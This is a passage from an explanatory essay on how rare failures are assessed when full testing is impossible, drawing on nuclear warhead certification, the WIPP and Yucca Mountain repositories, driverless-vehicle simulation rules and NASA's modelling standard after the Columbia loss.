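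For this reason, the National Academies' *QMU and the RRW Program* says that any new warhead certified without a test must be "close" to designs that worked. The RRW, or Reliable Replacement Warhead, was a proposed design with larger margins that Congress refused to fund in the 2008 budget. A design between two tested ones is much safer to certify than one beyond them, and the reviewers wanted critical M/U ratios above about 3. But the laboratories had no accepted way to measure closeness, and a change could improve one margin while reducing another. Extra plutonium, for example, makes a sufficiently powerful explosion more certain but may make an accidental one more likely.

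However, the test record is a poor source of statistics. Eardley and colleagues note that it often contains little information about a particular function of a particular weapon type, and that new tests would not change this. To show with 95% confidence that at least 99% of one type of warhead work, the United States would need about 300 tests of that type without a failure, a quarter of all the tests it has ever done. The old tests are valuable because they involved all the real physics, including whatever the codes omit.

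### The testing debate in 2026

In October 2025 President Trump ordered nuclear tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. The order reopened the question of whether simulation is enough, though most of the debate has been about other issues. Navy Times' *Nominee to head US nuclear forces sees no need for warhead tests* (2026) reports that Admiral Richard Correll, who commands US nuclear forces, endorsed the latest finding that the warheads are reliable without explosive tests. Some experts argue that only such tests can verify ageing warheads.

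At a Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) hearing in May, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said that reliability does not require explosive testing, but that the president might have other reasons for it. Brandon Williams, who heads the agency that runs the weapons laboratories, told the senators that it conducts more than 1,000 tests a year on all kinds of stockpile components. Those tests are independent evidence, unlike the confidence of officials defending their own programme. The station's owners could copy that part of the programme.

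The other reasons mostly concern rivals. The United States alleges that China carried out a very small nuclear test in June 2020 and that Russia has also tested secretly. Both countries deny it. The seismic data on the Chinese event are inconclusive, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), which opposes a return to testing. The association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) reports that in October an American official attacked the test ban treaty as impossible to verify, and that the prospects for proposed talks on better monitoring were uncertain. Detecting small tests also depends on real measurements. On 30 September, Williams's agency, the NNSA, set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to improve its ability to recognise a low-yield nuclear explosion (NNSA, 2026).

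### How performance assessment covers a million years

A waste repository has no test record comparable to that from past nuclear tests, because no one has observed buried waste for 10,000 years. The forecast of how much radioactive material will escape is called a performance assessment. The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant in New Mexico, which stores plutonium-contaminated waste in a salt bed about 650 metres down, must meet limits for 10,000 years. Yucca Mountain in Nevada was proposed as a repository for spent reactor fuel but never received a licence. American rules for the site limited the radiation dose to people nearby to 15 millirem a year for the first 10,000 years and 100 millirem a year after that, up to a million years. The average American receives about 300 millirem a year from natural sources.

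Analysts begin with a list of several hundred features, events and processes that might matter, such as earthquakes, corrosion and future drilling. American rules let them drop anything with less than one chance in 10,000 of happening in 10,000 years (about 10⁻⁸ a year), and anything that would make no significant difference to the result.

That threshold looks very strict, but it becomes less so over a longer period. An event with a probability of 10⁻⁸ a year has a 1% chance of happening in a million years. If analysts dropped 100 independent events that were all just below the threshold, the chance that at least one would happen in that time is:

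1 − e^(−100 × 10⁻⁸ × 10⁶) = 1 − e^(−1) ≈ 63%

For Yucca Mountain, the regulators dealt with part of this problem by requiring the million-year calculation to include specific processes, such as earthquakes, volcanic activity, climate change and corrosion. Screening can also accidentally remove an interaction between two processes if analysts judge them separately and each is harmless alone.

The New Mexico assessment then samples what remains, using the two loops described for the station, one for ignorance and one for chance. The outer loop draws three sets of 100 combinations of uncertain values, such as how easily fluid moves through the salt. For each combination, the inner loop generates 10,000 random futures, which differ mainly in when and where people drill into the repository by mistake. The rules allow at most a 1 in 10 chance of exceeding the release limit and a 1 in 1,000 chance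 of exceeding ten times the limit.

A hundred combinations are few for so many unknowns, so the analysts use Latin hypercube sampling. They divide the distribution of each unknown into 100 equally likely slices and use every slice exactly once. This covers each unknown evenly, but not the combinations of unknowns. If a large release requires two unknowns to be in their worst slices together, a set of 100 has only a 1% chance of containing that pair.

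Sampling also cannot correct for an input that goes out of date. The assessments base the drilling rate on the past century's drilling in the surrounding region, which is rich in oil and gas. The rate roughly doubled between 1996 and 2019, from about 47 to about 99 boreholes per square kilometre per 10,000 years, while the forecast covers 10,000 years.

### Natural analogues and their limits

Geologists check some of the slow processes against natural and archaeological examples. At Oklo in Gabon, uranium deposits underwent fission about two billion years ago, and the plutonium they produced hardly moved before it decayed. Roman nails from Inchtuthil in Scotland provide a comparison for metal containers. Soldiers buried more than 800,000 of them in a pit around AD 87, and the outer nails rusted into a crust that protected the ones inside.

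The great advantage of an analogue is that it has run for the whole period in real surroundings, with all the real interactions. But its starting conditions are usually uncertain, and people can study only what survived. Uranium deposits that washed away a billion years ago can't be counted, so the surviving ones make burial look safer than it is. Analogues are therefore better for showing that a process can be slow than for estimating how likely it is to be slow.

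### Chlorine-36 at Yucca Mountain

Yucca Mountain is dry, and the prevailing view early in the project was that what little water it held seeped slowly through the pores of the rock. In 1996 Los Alamos scientists reported unusually high levels of chlorine-36 in some samples from a tunnel about 300 metres down. Nuclear tests in the Pacific in the 1950s had spread this isotope around the world, so some water seemed to have reached the tunnel from the surface in about 40 years.

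No plausible seepage rate in the model could explain the samples. If water occupies a tenth of the rock's volume and seeps in at 0.1 millimetres a year, it moves down by 1 millimetre a year and takes 300,000 years to reach the tunnel. If it seeps in at 5 millimetres a year, it takes 6,000 years. To arrive in 40 years, it would have to seep in at 750 millimetres a year, about four times the rainfall. The water must have taken a different route, through faults and fractures, and the model had to include these fast paths.

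A second team, from the US Geological Survey and the Livermore laboratory, then examined samples from the same area and did not find the bomb-test signal. Los Alamos found it again, and a third study did not resolve the disagreement. The Energy Department cautiously kept the fast paths in its model. In its 2008 licence application, it calculated average doses that peaked at about 0.24 millirem a year in the first 10,000 years and about 2 millirem a year over a million years, far below the limits.

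The episode is partly encouraging because a fairly cheap measurement revealed a possible omission in the model. But the scientists could make that measurement only because bomb tests had happened to leave behind chlorine that served as a dated tracer.

### The drum that ruptured in 2014

On 14 February 2014, a waste drum in the New Mexico repository overheated and burst. Workers at Los Alamos had packed it with nitrate salts and an absorbent made from wheat-based cat litter instead of a mineral litter, and the mixture reacted. Nobody was underground. A small amount of radioactive material leaked past the ventilation filters, about 20 workers on the surface received low doses, and the repository took no more waste for almost three years.

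The 10,000-year performance assessment did not forecast this because it covers the repository after it is sealed. A separate safety analysis covers the years of operation. That analysis relied on rules about what a drum may contain, which should have made such a reaction very improbable. Investigators later criticised the analysis, partly because it did not treat the ventilation system as essential safety equipment.

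The repository had been open for 15 years. Energy Department safety analyses define "extremely unlikely" accidents as those expected less than once in 10,000 years, and a site with that accident rate would have had at most a 0.15% chance of an accident in 15 years. One release in that time is compatible, at 95% confidence, with true rates from about once in 3 years to once in 600. That range is too wide to establish the rate, but it excludes any estimate of one release in thousands of years.

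The cause was a change of absorbent hundreds of kilometres away, and it affected hundreds of drums. A better model of salt or groundwater would have made no difference. The equivalent for the station might be a supplier changing the grease in all three pumps without telling the owners. The owners could guard against this by testing samples from the batch they install.

### What vehicle regulators ask of a simulator

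Car regulators have an easier task than weapons or waste agencies, because manufacturers can compare simulated drives with real ones. On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules consist of a regulation for approving vehicles, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists as number 185, and a parallel Global Technical Regulation. Manufacturers must combine simulation with track and road tests, present a documented safety case, and monitor their vehicles after release.

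The rules do not set a maximum crash rate. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the draft relied on audited safety management rather than explicit performance figures, and put significant weight on whether the tests were credible. UN News (2026) says that virtual testing tools must meet strict credibility criteria. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a guide to interpreting the rules was still a draft in the spring, and a revised version was due in September.

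The European Union has required a similar credibility assessment for self-driving vehicles since 2022. An older type of UN rule covers systems that only assist a driver, and the version on EUR-Lex has an annex on credibility assessment. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) has also written technical guidance.

Under the EU principles, the manufacturer has to show what the simulator can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, whether its code and data are sound, whether the staff are trained to use it, and whether it suits the intended tests. A company that wants to use simulated emergency stops as evidence would state the speeds and road surfaces that its braking model covers, trace the tyre data to their source, and check that smaller time steps give the same stopping distance. It would then compare simulated stops with stops on a track, against an error limit that it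 had set and justified. If the track tests covered dry and wet roads at up to 60 kilometres an hour, the simulated stops would not count as evidence for icy roads.

This would catch many bad simulators, but it is much less useful for rare crashes, because a company can repeat an emergency stop a hundred times on a track but cannot repeat a one-in-a-million combination of events that it has never seen. Dividing the work can also leave gaps. A guideline from ISO, the international standards body, covers the qualification of whole virtual test environments but excludes the validation of individual models, such as those of sensors, so someone else has to do that. Car developers can at least use monitoring and staged deployment to catch what they missed.

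### NASA's standard for models

NASA's standard grew partly out of the loss of *Columbia* in 2003. While the Shuttle was in orbit, engineers used a program called Crater to estimate the damage from foam that had struck it. The foam was about 400 times larger than the debris in the program's test data, so the estimate was an extrapolation. Crater predicted that the foam would penetrate the heat-resistant tiles. The engineers discounted this because the program usually overestimated damage from small debris, although that experience applied only within the tested range.

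The standard instructs analysts to warn decision-makers when they use a model outside its validated range, and to rate the evidence on several factors, including input data quality, the treatment of uncertainty and the model's history of use. The original validation scale ran from 0 (insufficient evidence) to 4 (agreement with data from the real system in its real environment). The station's battery model might reach 3 through laboratory tests, but the model of the whole station over 50 years could not reach 4 until the mission was over.

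NASA's standard sets no general pass mark, so its ratings inform a decision but do not determine it. A vehicle authority can refuse approval, which makes its assessment harder to ignore, although NASA's ratings show weak evidence more openly. The station's owners would probably want to combine the two approaches, with someone outside the project deciding whether the ratings are good enough.

### Which safeguards cover the two weak points

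The safeguards in these fields differ in how well they deal with the probabilities of rare events and with interactions that the model omits.

| Safeguard | Rare events | Omitted interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Old full-scale nuclear tests | Little help, because there are too few of each type | Can reveal those that occurred in a test |
| Component and non-nuclear experiments | Help for parts that engineers can test in large numbers | Only those inside the part tested |
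| Large M/U ratios | Help if the tail is not too heavy | Help only if the interaction acts at a listed gate |
| Scenario screening | Depends on the probabilities that analysts supply | Covers only what is on the list |
| Random sampling of parameters | Covers only the ranges supplied | No help |
| Natural analogues | Some help for slow processes, biased towards survivors | Can reveal natural ones |
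| Monitoring after release | Helps for large fleets | Can reveal them, after the fact |
| Code checks, documentation and staff training | No help | No help |

The safeguards in the last row are necessary because a coding error can invalidate everything else. But they are also the easiest to audit, and a regulator could approve extensive records of them without learning anything about the worst storm or the heat from the radio. Margins help protect even against effects that nobody has identified. A pump with more voltage than it needs will tolerate many small effects of this kind, provided they all act by lowering the voltage.

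The station has no old tests that cover interactions nobody has listed, and monitoring would reveal them too late. Its engineers might still find an analogue, such as a mast or a weather hut abandoned near the site decades ago. It would be worth checking what the frost, salt and birds have done to it.
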